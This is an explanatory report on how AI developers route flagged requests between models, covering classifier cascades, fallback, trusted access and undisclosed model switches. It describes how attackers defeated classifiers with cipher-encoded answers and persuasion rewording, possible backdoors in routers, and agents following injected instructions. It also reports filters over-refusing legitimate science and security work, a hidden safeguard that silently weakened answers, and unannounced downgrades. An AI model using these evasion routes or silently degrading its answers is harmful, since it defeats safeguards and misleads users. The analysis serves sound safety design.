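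OpenAI watches accounts because serious cyberattacks involve many steps, few of which look alarming by themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might be fixing the code or preparing to attack it. The wording of the request can't show which, but knowing who the user is and what else they have asked for can help.

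The drawback is that a new account starts with more freedom than a new Fable 5 user has. OpenAI says the system could fail if a malicious user passes the identity check, a banned user returns under another name, or an attacker splits a campaign into small requests that each count as low risk.

The companies also disagree about what is dangerous. Anthropic treats reverse engineering malware as benign, whereas OpenAI lists it among the uses that Trusted Access supports. A security analyst could therefore do this work freely on Anthropic's model but need to verify their identity to keep doing it on OpenAI's.

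### Blocked researchers and defenders

The case for fallback is that it allowed an earlier release and gives flagged users a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Lawyers, accountants and most programmers got a better model in June without waiting for a more precise biology classifier.

The objection is that the burden falls on people whose work could do the most good. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, where it thinks AI has the most to offer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that some users had complained before Fable 5 that the company's filters blocked harmless requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported that examples of the new filters at work were spreading online soon after launch, and that the filters appeared quite sensitive. It called this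 frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and more strongly criticized separate safeguards on AI development that the company had described only in the system card.

The objection goes further for security defenders, because blocking them may make other people less safe. Anthropic accepts the long-standing view among security experts that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, so it wants Fable 5 to find ordinary vulnerabilities. It makes an exception for flaws that other widely available models can't find. But defenders have the fewest other ways to find those flaws, so a hospital or water company may lose the help it most needs.

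A false alarm also reduces answer quality more as the default model improves and the receiving model stays the same. Anthropic can't send flagged requests to its latest Opus model, because that model has become dangerous too. The results below, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, show that Opus 5.5 without safeguards outperforms Mythos 5.1 in both cybersecurity and protein design.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
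|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-stage cyber scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Flagged cybersecurity requests therefore still go to Opus 4.8, the same model as at launch, even though Fable is now two versions further on.

Anthropic has responded to researchers and defenders with trusted access, which gives vetted users a strong model with fewer restrictions. At launch, it promised a small number of biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, and it runs a Cyber Verification Program for security teams. Each programme relaxes restrictions only in the user's own field, which limits the damage if a malicious person gets in.

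Trusted access works well for a pharmaceutical company or a large security firm, but is less helpful to a graduate student, an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains small but widely used software. The life sciences programme, for example, gives access to verified organisations. Trusted access also moves part of the risk from the classifier to the vetting process. An impostor who passes vetting no longer has to disguise individual requests, so one vetting mistake can do more harm than one miss by the classifier.

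### The November 2026 pause and the current rules

By late 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its classifiers were not good enough for the models it planned to release next. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

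News reports tended to merge this pause with another decision announced in the same essay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, with a target date of January. The release pause, as Amodei describes it, lasts until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that this pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

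The statement shows a limit to the argument that fallback allows earlier release. In June, Anthropic compensated for a crude classifier by flagging almost everything to do with biology. That works while the default model's dangerous abilities are mostly in a few subjects that most users rarely need. It works less well in cybersecurity, where dangerous requests closely resemble ordinary programming, one of the main uses of these models. It is unclear from the passage Johnson quotes whether the classifiers missed too many dangerous requests or flagged too many harmless ones. Each miss is more harmful with a more capable model, so a miss rate that Anthropic accepted for Fable 5 could be too high for its successor.

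The pause leaves existing models available, including Fable 5.2, the current version. Fallback now also applies to some of the Opus models, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out. The receiving model depends on the subject:

| Model the user has chosen | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
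| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Whichever of these models the user has chosen, a dual-use question about toxins therefore ends up with Opus 5, and a flagged request to break into a network ends up with Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to serious harm, so it doesn't redirect biology questions from Opus 5.

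Other subjects follow different rules. Opus 5.5 passes a few requests about building advanced language models to Opus 5, but both models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning. The receiving model has its own safeguards and may also block a request. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose a weaker model. Developers who use Anthropic's API still have to set up fallback themselves.

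## How misses and false alarms add up

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are risky, and its front classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. The classifier catches 950 risky requests and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 ordinary requests, producing 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged requests are risky, so the positive predictive value is 8.7%.

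Better sensitivity would barely change the positive predictive value. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 risky requests, the value would be only 9.1%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% instead would lift it to 49%.

### Adding a second check

A developer can cut the false alarms with a cascade, or checks in series, which acts on a flagged request only if a second check also flags it. If the second check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it clears all but about 500 of the 9,990 false alarms. But it also clears 95 of the 950 risky requests that the first check caught, so misses rise from 50 to 145.

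When stages run in series, their sensitivities multiply (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%), and so do their false-alarm rates (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%). Each added stage therefore increases misses and reduces false alarms.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a layer that used little compute quickly threw out the vast majority of candidates. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives the example of a detector with 15 stages, each of which must keep at least 99.5% of true matches but may let through half of everything else. At those rates, the whole detector passes about 3 in 100,000 false matches and keeps 93% of true ones (0.995¹⁵). If each stage kept 95% of true matches, the whole detector would keep only 46%. Designers therefore set the early thresholds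 low and leave fine distinctions to later stages.

The opposite rule is to act if either check flags a request, which engineers call putting the checks in parallel. Only requests that both checks miss get through, which is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 5, if the two fail independently. False alarms rise to about 59,440. The second check also has to run on every request that the front classifier did not flag.

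| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Requests the second check reads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Front classifier alone | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0 |
| Act only if both flag | 145 | 500 | 63% | 10,940 |
| Act if either flags | 5 | 59,440 | 1.6% | 989,060 |

### When both checks make the same mistakes

The multiplication is valid only if a request that fools one check is no more likely than any other to fool the second. This is usually untrue of two classifiers trained on similar data. Both may flag a vaccine researcher's question because it is full of virus names, and miss a dangerous question written in bland laboratory language.

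When checks run in series, the harmful shared errors are those on ordinary requests, because the second check then fails to clear the first's false alarms. If the second check wrongly flags 40% of the front classifier's roughly 10,000 false alarms instead of 5%, about 4,000 remain rather than 500.

With checks in parallel, the problem is shared misses. If the checks have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss a risky request is

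m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

A correlation of 0.3 between the two checks' misses raises the probability that both miss the same risky request from 0.5% to about 2.5%, so 25 risky requests get through instead of 5. In the worst case, the second check misses all 50 requests that the front classifier missed, and it adds tens of thousands of false alarms without catching any more risky requests. The same correlation slightly helps checks in series, where misses fall from 145 to about 125 because the two checks more often miss the same request.

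Multiplying is still valid if the developer measures the second check's error rate on the right requests. For checks in series, those are the requests that the front classifier flagged, not a general test set. For checks in parallel, they are the requests that the front classifier missed, and finding them requires sampling unflagged traffic.

### What a miss has to cost

Whether 145 misses and 500 false alarms are better than 50 and 9,990 depends on how bad each error is. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a request is risky. As with Fable 5's safety margin, acting is cheaper when

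p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%, provided the scores are calibrated.

The same formula shows when a second check in series is worth having. The second check clears 95 risky requests and about 9,490 ordinary ones, so a request it clears has a 0.99% chance of being risky. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that is almost exactly the threshold, and it hardly matters whether the system acts on these requests. If misses are worse than that, the developer should act on every request the front classifier flags, even if the second check clears it.

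The table gives each rule's weighted total of misses and false alarms for the million requests, counting each false alarm as 1 and assuming the two checks fail independently.

| Rule | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No classifier | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Front classifier alone | 10,500 | 15,000 | 510,000 |
| Act only if both flag | 2,000 | 15,000 | 1,450,000 |
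| Act if either flags | 59,500 | 59,900 | 109,000 |

When a miss does only as much harm as 10 false alarms, using the front classifier alone does slightly more harm than using none, despite its 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Acting on either flag becomes the least harmful rule once a miss does more harm than about 1,100 false alarms. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, that threshold rises to roughly 1,950.

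Developers can rarely put a number on C_miss, but choosing a threshold commits them to one anyway, whether or not anyone has said so.

### What the switch itself gains

Blocking a flagged request prevents the harm an answer could do, but routing it sends it to another model, whose answer may also do harm. When the system routes requests, catching a risky one therefore prevents only the difference between the harm the default model would have done and the harm the receiving model does.

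Let π be the base rate, m the miss rate, f the share of ordinary requests flagged by mistake, and c the cost of one such mistake. Let h_D be the average harm when the default model answers a risky request, and h_R the average harm when the receiving model does. The expected harm per request is

H = π[m·h_D + (1 − m)·h_R] + (1 − π)·f·c.

Without a router it would be π·h_D. Subtracting one from the other gives the benefit of routing:

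π(1 − m)(h_D − h_R) − (1 − π)·f·c.

If the two models do equal harm, the first term is zero and the router only adds false alarms. This would apply to ChatGPT users in distress if the default model also receives flagged conversations, as seems likely. In the million-request example, there are 10.5 false alarms for every risky request caught, so routing reduces total harm only if each correct switch prevents more than 10.5 times the harm of a false alarm. If risky requests were ten times rarer, each correct switch would have to prevent about 105 times the harm of a false alarm.

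Models can differ widely in how often harmful prompts succeed. Zhang and colleagues tested 250 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, on two older models. The prompts succeeded 10.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 76% of the time on the weaker Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. If a service used Mixtral by default and escalated risky requests to GPT-4o with the 95% sensitivity used above, about 137 of 1,000 such prompts would succeed, compared with 760 without routing.

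A perfect classifier would only reduce the 137 to 104. Most of the remaining harm comes from requests that the classifier caught and GPT-4o then answered, so the developer would gain more from a safer receiving model than from a better classifier.

If the models are swapped, so that GPT-4o is the default and the same classifier sends flagged requests to Mixtral, successful prompts rise from 104 to 727. This doesn't rule out fallback, but to judge a fallback system, h_D and h_R have to measure how much the answers help an attacker rather than how many prompts got an answer.

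### From rejecting a case to choosing who handles it

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out an early form of the threshold rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can either name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for a rejection, the machine should reject a character whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds t. In 1970, Chow showed how t determines the tradeoff between errors and rejections. At a threshold of 5%, rejecting another 1,000 borderline characters would prevent about 50 errors.

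*Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (2012) applies similar reasoning to systems in which each stage adds a new measurement, such as another sensor, and has to decide on partial information. It compares optimising all the stages together with a "myopic" strategy, in which each stage decides using only its own confidence. A front classifier with a fixed threshold is myopic in this sense. It might do better if it sent the second check low-scoring requests of the kinds that check judges well, and decided cases itself where the second check is no better.

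Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, whoever takes over the case. Later work on "learning to defer" removes that simplification, starting with *Predict Responsibly* (2018), in which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained models to pass cases to an outside decision-maker while accounting for that decision-maker's errors and biases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) devised a training objective that, with enough data, leads to the best division of cases between a classifier and a human expert. Under that division, the classifier keeps a hard case if the expert would do even worse on it.

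For a safety router, this means predicting h_D − h_R for each request, rather than how risky the request is. Helping someone scan a network for weaknesses may be risky, but if the weaker model can do it equally well, switching to it prevents no harm. The classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic describe mostly judge a request's subject and danger. Developers account for the difference between the models beforehand, when they choose which subjects to route.

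### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI's biology safeguard for GPT-5 runs a topic classifier, then a reasoning monitor. OpenAI reports that the topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and that 73.7% of what it flagged was biology. On a deliberately hard test, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

Multiplying the two sensitivities gives about 80%, so roughly one hard case in five would get past the monitors. This estimate is rough because the 96.0% covers all biology, most of it harmless, and a dangerous request may be more obviously biological than average or carefully disguised. The same calculation for GPT-5.3-Codex, using OpenAI's 90% minimum for its topic classifier, gives about 70% for risky prompts and 80% for risky responses.

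As with the Codex monitor, the share of flags that are correct could be lower in real traffic, where dangerous requests are rarer than in the test.

GPT-5's training is another layer of protection. Without any monitors, its reasoning version gave safe answers to 92.1% of hard prompts written by biologists. If the monitors failed independently of the model, about 1.5% of such prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. The true rate is probably higher, because an odd phrasing that misleads the model could also mislead the monitors. OpenAI later said that it trains GPT-5.6 to handle biology safely in a separate process from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

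The figures for GPT-5.6 show how correlated misses on prompts and misses on responses can remain. OpenAI tested the whole cascade on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples. The last column below gives the overall figure calculated as if the two kinds of miss were independent.

| Subject | Prompts caught | Responses caught | Overall, as published | Overall, if independent |
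|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but that figure is higher than the other two, so it probably counts conversations caught at either point. If so, the cybersecurity monitors missed 19.4% of risky conversations, almost four times the 5.1% expected if their errors were independent. Checking both the prompt and the response caught less than one percentage point more than checking the response alone. If all three figures come from the same conversations, the correlation between misses at the two points is about 0.8 in cybersecurity and 0.4 in biology. The same kind of reasoning monitor decides at both points, so it is not surprising that the two checks often miss the same conversations.

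The current design uses both ways of combining checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), several fast classifiers screen each conversation for biology and cybersecurity, and a flag from any of them sends it to the reasoning monitor, which decides whether to block the response. Parallel checks make sense at the first stage, where a false alarm uses only some computing time. They can't correct a mistake by the reasoning monitor, which makes the final decision.

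The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested that model with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The miss rate therefore fell by 16.7 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate rose by 3.7 points.

If 1 in 1,000 biology requests is dangerous, the change is worthwhile once a miss is more than about 220 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, a miss only needs to be 22 times as bad. Both numbers depend on SecureBio's test questions resembling what people ask, and its scoring gives every dangerous answer the same weight.

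### Anthropic's second-generation classifiers

A cascade uses an average of c₁ + e·c₂ compute per request, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute that the first and second stages use on each request they process, and e is the share of requests that the first stage passes on. In the first two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues built, c₁ was about 0.33 of c₂ and e was about 0.10, so the average was about 0.43 of c₂, most of it from the first stage.

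Saving more required a first stage that used less compute, and a probe uses almost none because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. In the final system, a probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The total compute falls to about 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold saving that Anthropic's researchers measured.

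One study compared four systems by paying people to attack them. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Requests refused in real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
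| Two classifiers in series | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The oldest system ran two checks in parallel, one on the prompt and one on the response. The single classifier that replaced them checked both together, and attackers broke it at about half the rate. Some attacks on the older system had the model write its answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. The response classifier could not decode the answer because it did not have the prompt.

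There is strong evidence for the savings but only weak evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break. At the rate found for two classifiers in series, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time, so finding only one is consistent with no improvement. The test questions and the model behind the classifiers also changed between some rounds.

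For each request that the probe passes on, the final system adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's. The probe's score therefore still counts at the second check, whereas in a strict series the second check could overrule the probe completely. If a positive total means a refusal, a request that scores +4 on the probe and −2 on the classifier totals +1.3, and the system refuses it, although a strict series would have let it through.

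Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. They ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks less similarly than two ordinary classifiers did, and together they let fewer attacks through than the two classifiers combined. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the result look better than it should, although equal weights did nearly as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a finding that probes are better than language models at stopping requests written in cipher, which may be one reason the mistakes differ.

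Scientists may get far more refusals than the 0.05% average suggests. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. For Anthropic's first-generation system, *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on one standard set of chemistry questions and 26% on a much harder set. If expert chemists sent a service questions like the harder ones and 1 in 1,000 was risky, fewer than 1 in 250 flags would be correct, even if the classifier caught 95% of the risky questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without letting more attacks through, so a developer can recover some of that accuracy by using more computing power.

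## Wrong destinations and undisclosed switches

A router built to save money can do its job well and still send a dangerous request to the wrong model. For example, a convincing phishing email is easy to write, so such a router would typically send the request to a cheaper model.

### Routers that ignore risk

Kassem and colleagues ran 50 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, through three RouteLLM routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. The routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the prompts to GPT-4o, compared with about 50% if the choice had been random.

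Mistral-7B complied with every prompt, plain or disguised. GPT-4o refused all the plain prompts and all those disguised with a computer-generated string of characters, but complied with 60% of those reworded with persuasion techniques. If the routing shares hold for the plain prompts, about 96% of them would have succeeded under the first router, compared with none if GPT-4o had answered them all.

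The routers' training data may explain the pattern. Of the 48 prompts that one router sent to Mistral, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. Kassem and colleagues see a possible backdoor, which would let someone steer harmful prompts towards a weak model by planting training examples. The similarity is also consistent with a more mundane explanation. The data records which answers people preferred, and some voters may have preferred a weak model's compliant answer to a strong model's refusal.

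Words unrelated to danger also changed which model received a request. When the researchers added coding or mathematics terms to questions about writing, science and role-play, an average of 98% switched to the stronger model.

Of two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock service, one chose between two Llama 3 models and sent 69.3% of the harmful prompts to the larger one. The other chose between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent only 10% to Sonnet. Whether the second router is less safe depends on how often Haiku refuses, and the study gives no success rates for that pair.

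These results are now mostly of historical interest, because newer small models may refuse many of the prompts that Mistral-7B answered. But the usual router tests wouldn't show whether the problem remains. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes several large router benchmarks and credits Kassem and colleagues with extending evaluation beyond accuracy to privacy and safety.

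Training a router to look for risk may help less than expected. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this on 393 harmful requests in seven categories, using answers from 44 models. They trained a router on some categories and tested it on others, since a safety router must handle unfamiliar kinds of requests. The router produced harmful answers 8.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the single model that looked safest in the training data. When the router had only two models to choose from, the figures were 22.3% and 23.0%. In 91% of those pairings, it sent every test request to the model a developer would have picked anyway.

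Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing a good model, which a developer can do without a router. But the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. The comparison counts harmful answers without measuring how much they would help an attacker, so it is better evidence about escalation than about fallback.

A router can also act too early. AgentDojo tests AI agents on harmless user requests that involve reading data, which may contain hidden malicious instructions. The agent encounters those instructions only after the router has chosen a model. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router that chose before the task began would reduce harm by at most two percentage points, partly because the safest models in that test almost never failed, leaving little room for improvement.

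### What the receiving model inherits

*MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most routers look only at the latest message. In WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, 41% had more than one turn. Someone who describes COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" wants advice for a sick person, but the question alone looks like a request for a recipe.

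If the router receives the whole conversation, a long block of code can obscure an unrelated question that follows it. Searching for the most similar earlier messages can fail too, since a question about food may share few words with an earlier message about symptoms. Xue and colleagues trained a router to decide how much history each message needs. It matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3% less cost than the best rival router. They measured only quality and cost, so the result doesn't show whether the router would detect a risk that built up over several messages.

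Keeping a long conversation with the same model is also cheaper, because the model can reuse its earlier processing. Xue and colleagues cite prices for Claude Sonnet of $0.30 per million reused word fragments and $3.00 per million new ones. Rereading a conversation of 50,000 fragments would cost 1.5 cents with the same model and 15 cents with a new model priced the same. A router that weighed safety against cost would therefore need a stronger warning to switch models late in a conversation, when signs of a crisis may be clearest.

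After a switch, the new model normally receives the conversation, including replies it didn't write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested nine models by having one write the early replies and another write only the last. On a test that required following instructions accumulated over three turns, the final model's score ranged from 8 percentage points worse to 13 points better than when it had written every reply. A quarter of the 72 switches made a statistically significant difference, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance.

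In a reading test, the final model sometimes stuck to the previous model's answers even though it could still check the original passage. A careful model that takes over a conversation about self-harm might go along with earlier bad advice in the same way, though the study didn't measure safety. Switches between versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference in the reading test, which is mildly reassuring for OpenAI's distress routing, but some of them had a much larger effect on the instruction test.

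How much history to pass on seems to depend on whether the new model is stronger or weaker than the old one. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks. The new model always received the edited code files. In the table, 0% means the result was no better than using the weaker model throughout, and 100% means it was as good as using the stronger model throughout.

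| Switch | Model family | With the full history | Without the history |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Weaker to stronger | Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Weaker to stronger | GPT | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker | Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Stronger to weaker | GPT | 79% | 53% |

The stronger model did better without the weaker one's history, while the weaker model benefited from seeing how the stronger one had worked. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason in shopping, travel and search tasks, where a model tended to copy its predecessor's habits after a switch. After inheriting a smaller model's history, a larger model that usually checked its work did so about as rarely as the smaller one. Summarising the history reduced the copying and improved results when a stronger model took over, but made them worse when a weaker one did.

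If safety works like programming, keeping the conversation history can cause problems in both kinds of safety routing. In escalation, a careful model may copy bad behavior from the earlier replies, but deleting the conversation would also delete the signs of distress that caused the switch. OpenAI's safety summaries are a compromise that keeps the warning signs without the full text. In fallback, the history may preserve some of the help that the switch is meant to remove. If Fable 5 has completed half of an attack before the classifier triggers the switch, Opus 4.8 could continue from that work and get further than it would have alone. Ganz and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they tested ordinary programming, and a weaker model might still refuse to continue an attack.

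There is less direct evidence on safety. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated conversations for about 100 messages and found that models' replies became less safe. The decline continued even when the simulated user's messages became safer, which suggests that earlier unsafe replies were influencing later ones. The study didn't switch models mid-conversation, so it can't show whether a new model would also be influenced by the earlier replies.

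A small experiment in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) switched from a tiny model, which began each reply, to a much larger one, which finished it. Neither model should have answered any of the 80 test prompts directly. The tiny model refused 31, and the larger model steered 33 of the other 49 to a harmless answer. That left 16 prompts, a fifth of the total, with neither a refusal from the tiny model nor a harmless answer from the larger one. The larger model might have refused some of those 16 if it had written the whole reply.

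*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they often refused a dangerous request in conversation but carried it out when they could act through software. In the worst cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A developer who picks a receiving model because it refuses well in chat could therefore choose badly for an agent that can send emails or delete files. Ganz's and Choi's experiments did not test the opposite problem, in which the receiving model lacks a tool the task depends on, because both teams kept the tools the same across each switch.

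The more capable model isn't always the safer one either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this with new instructions in its chat app. Developers who use the model through the API write their own instructions, so they wouldn't automatically get the fix.

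### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model's system card described one safeguard that users would not see. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or training infrastructure. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers whose models might be equally dangerous but less protected. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the rules.

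Under this safeguard, Fable 5 still answered the request, whereas the biology and cybersecurity safeguards sent it to another model. Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective by rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or applying a small set of extra learned weights. The result resembled an undisclosed switch for the user, because a weaker system answered under Fable 5's name. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

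The next day, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". *Behold Mythos!* quotes similar criticism from the policy analyst Dean W. Ball. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of launch. In a statement reproduced in full in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

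The statement also explained the original decision, arguing that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden one, it said, can target fewer requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The first part of this argument is sound. Someone who keeps rewording a request learns from each notice whether the latest version got through, so a visible classifier needs a safety margin around the requests it is meant to stop. Without notices, that person has to infer the result from the quality of the answers, so the developer can use a narrower margin.

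The claim about false alarms is weaker, because hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. An engineer whose harmless chip design came back with errors would probably blame the model or the design, and so wouldn't report a false alarm. Anthropic could check flagged requests itself, but it would lose complaints that might help it find the classifier's errors. The secrecy was also incomplete, since rival developers could read in the system card that the safeguard existed and what it covered.

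### The Codex switches of February 2026

Users can expose routing errors. On February 12, 2026, a paying subscriber noticed that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had suddenly become slower and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on a forum for programmers, the subscriber reported that the logs showed GPT-5.2 answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex had given no notice of the change.

OpenAI had warned a week earlier that its new cybersecurity monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted what appears to be the company's explanation of the switches. According to this explanation, the checks were rerouting some users, who could verify their identity to regain access, and OpenAI planned to add notifications throughout Codex. A bug had reportedly flagged some people by mistake,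 and OpenAI appears to have fixed it soon afterwards.

The subscriber who had found the switch in the logs later wrote that it had happened again after verification. It's unclear from these reports how many people were affected. Because there was no notice, someone who had paid for the stronger model had to investigate a fault that OpenAI's software had already recorded. A user who didn't investigate could have spent the day relying on weaker code reviews.

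Users' options had improved by April, when Vaughan advised them to check the model name in Codex's output and report false alarms through a built-in command. Developers who connect to OpenAI's models directly can get a clearer signal. When a request looks suspicious, OpenAI may return the error code "cyber_policy" to some organisations whose data it does not retain, so their software can at least record what happened.

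### Whether to tell the user

OpenAI says ChatGPT will name the active model if asked, but this helps only users who already suspect a switch. Someone in distress is unlikely to ask. The routing also works message by message, so the answer may be out of date by the next reply.

Outsiders can't easily detect switches. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with companies that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, and notes that no single response can reveal this. Its method looks for responses that would be unusual for the advertised model, and was tested on 143,955 responses, far more than any one user will collect. Safety routing is even harder to catch this way, because an auditor who sends ordinary questions may never trigger it. Switches in the middle of a conversation are also harder to detect, because the new model can take on the identifiable style of the one before it, as *Contagious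 Fingerprints* (2026) found. The paper warns that a company could hide a substitution by switching late and keeping the first model's text in the conversation.

The case for hiding the switch is strongest in fallback, where some users are trying to find gaps in the classifier, but hiding it only slows them down. The weaker the receiving model is, the easier the switch is to notice. The Codex subscriber noticed it from the speed and feel of the replies, and an attacker who tests whether the code works would have even stronger evidence.

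Most of the people misled by hidden switches have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier flagged 10.5 harmless requests for every risky one it caught. If the service hid its switches, then for every misuser it hindered, about ten ordinary users would get a weaker answer and believe it came from the stronger model. In security work this could be dangerous, because a defender might take a clean report from the weaker model as proof that the code was safe.

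In escalation, hiding the switch has little security value, since few people in crisis are testing the system. A notice might make someone who has just confided in the chatbot feel judged or handed off. That is a reason to word the notice gently, or to show the model's name beside the reply without interrupting the conversation, but not to disclose the switch only when the user asks.

A developer can also disclose a switch without revealing much about the classifier. The notice can name the new model but omit the classifier's score and the words that triggered the switch. The developer can then limit repeated attempts or charge for them, as Anthropic does for blocked requests in some subjects. Khraishi and colleagues recommend that operators record which model wrote each turn and monitor the first replies after a switch. With access to such a record, the Codex subscriber would not have needed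 to search the logs.

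## Under-triage in emergency medicine and health chatbots

AI companies have published few figures on how often their classifiers miss risky requests in ordinary use. Hospitals can count their triage errors more easily because if a nurse rates a patient as stable and the patient needs a ventilator within the hour, the medical record shows both.

### How often nurses miss the sickest patients

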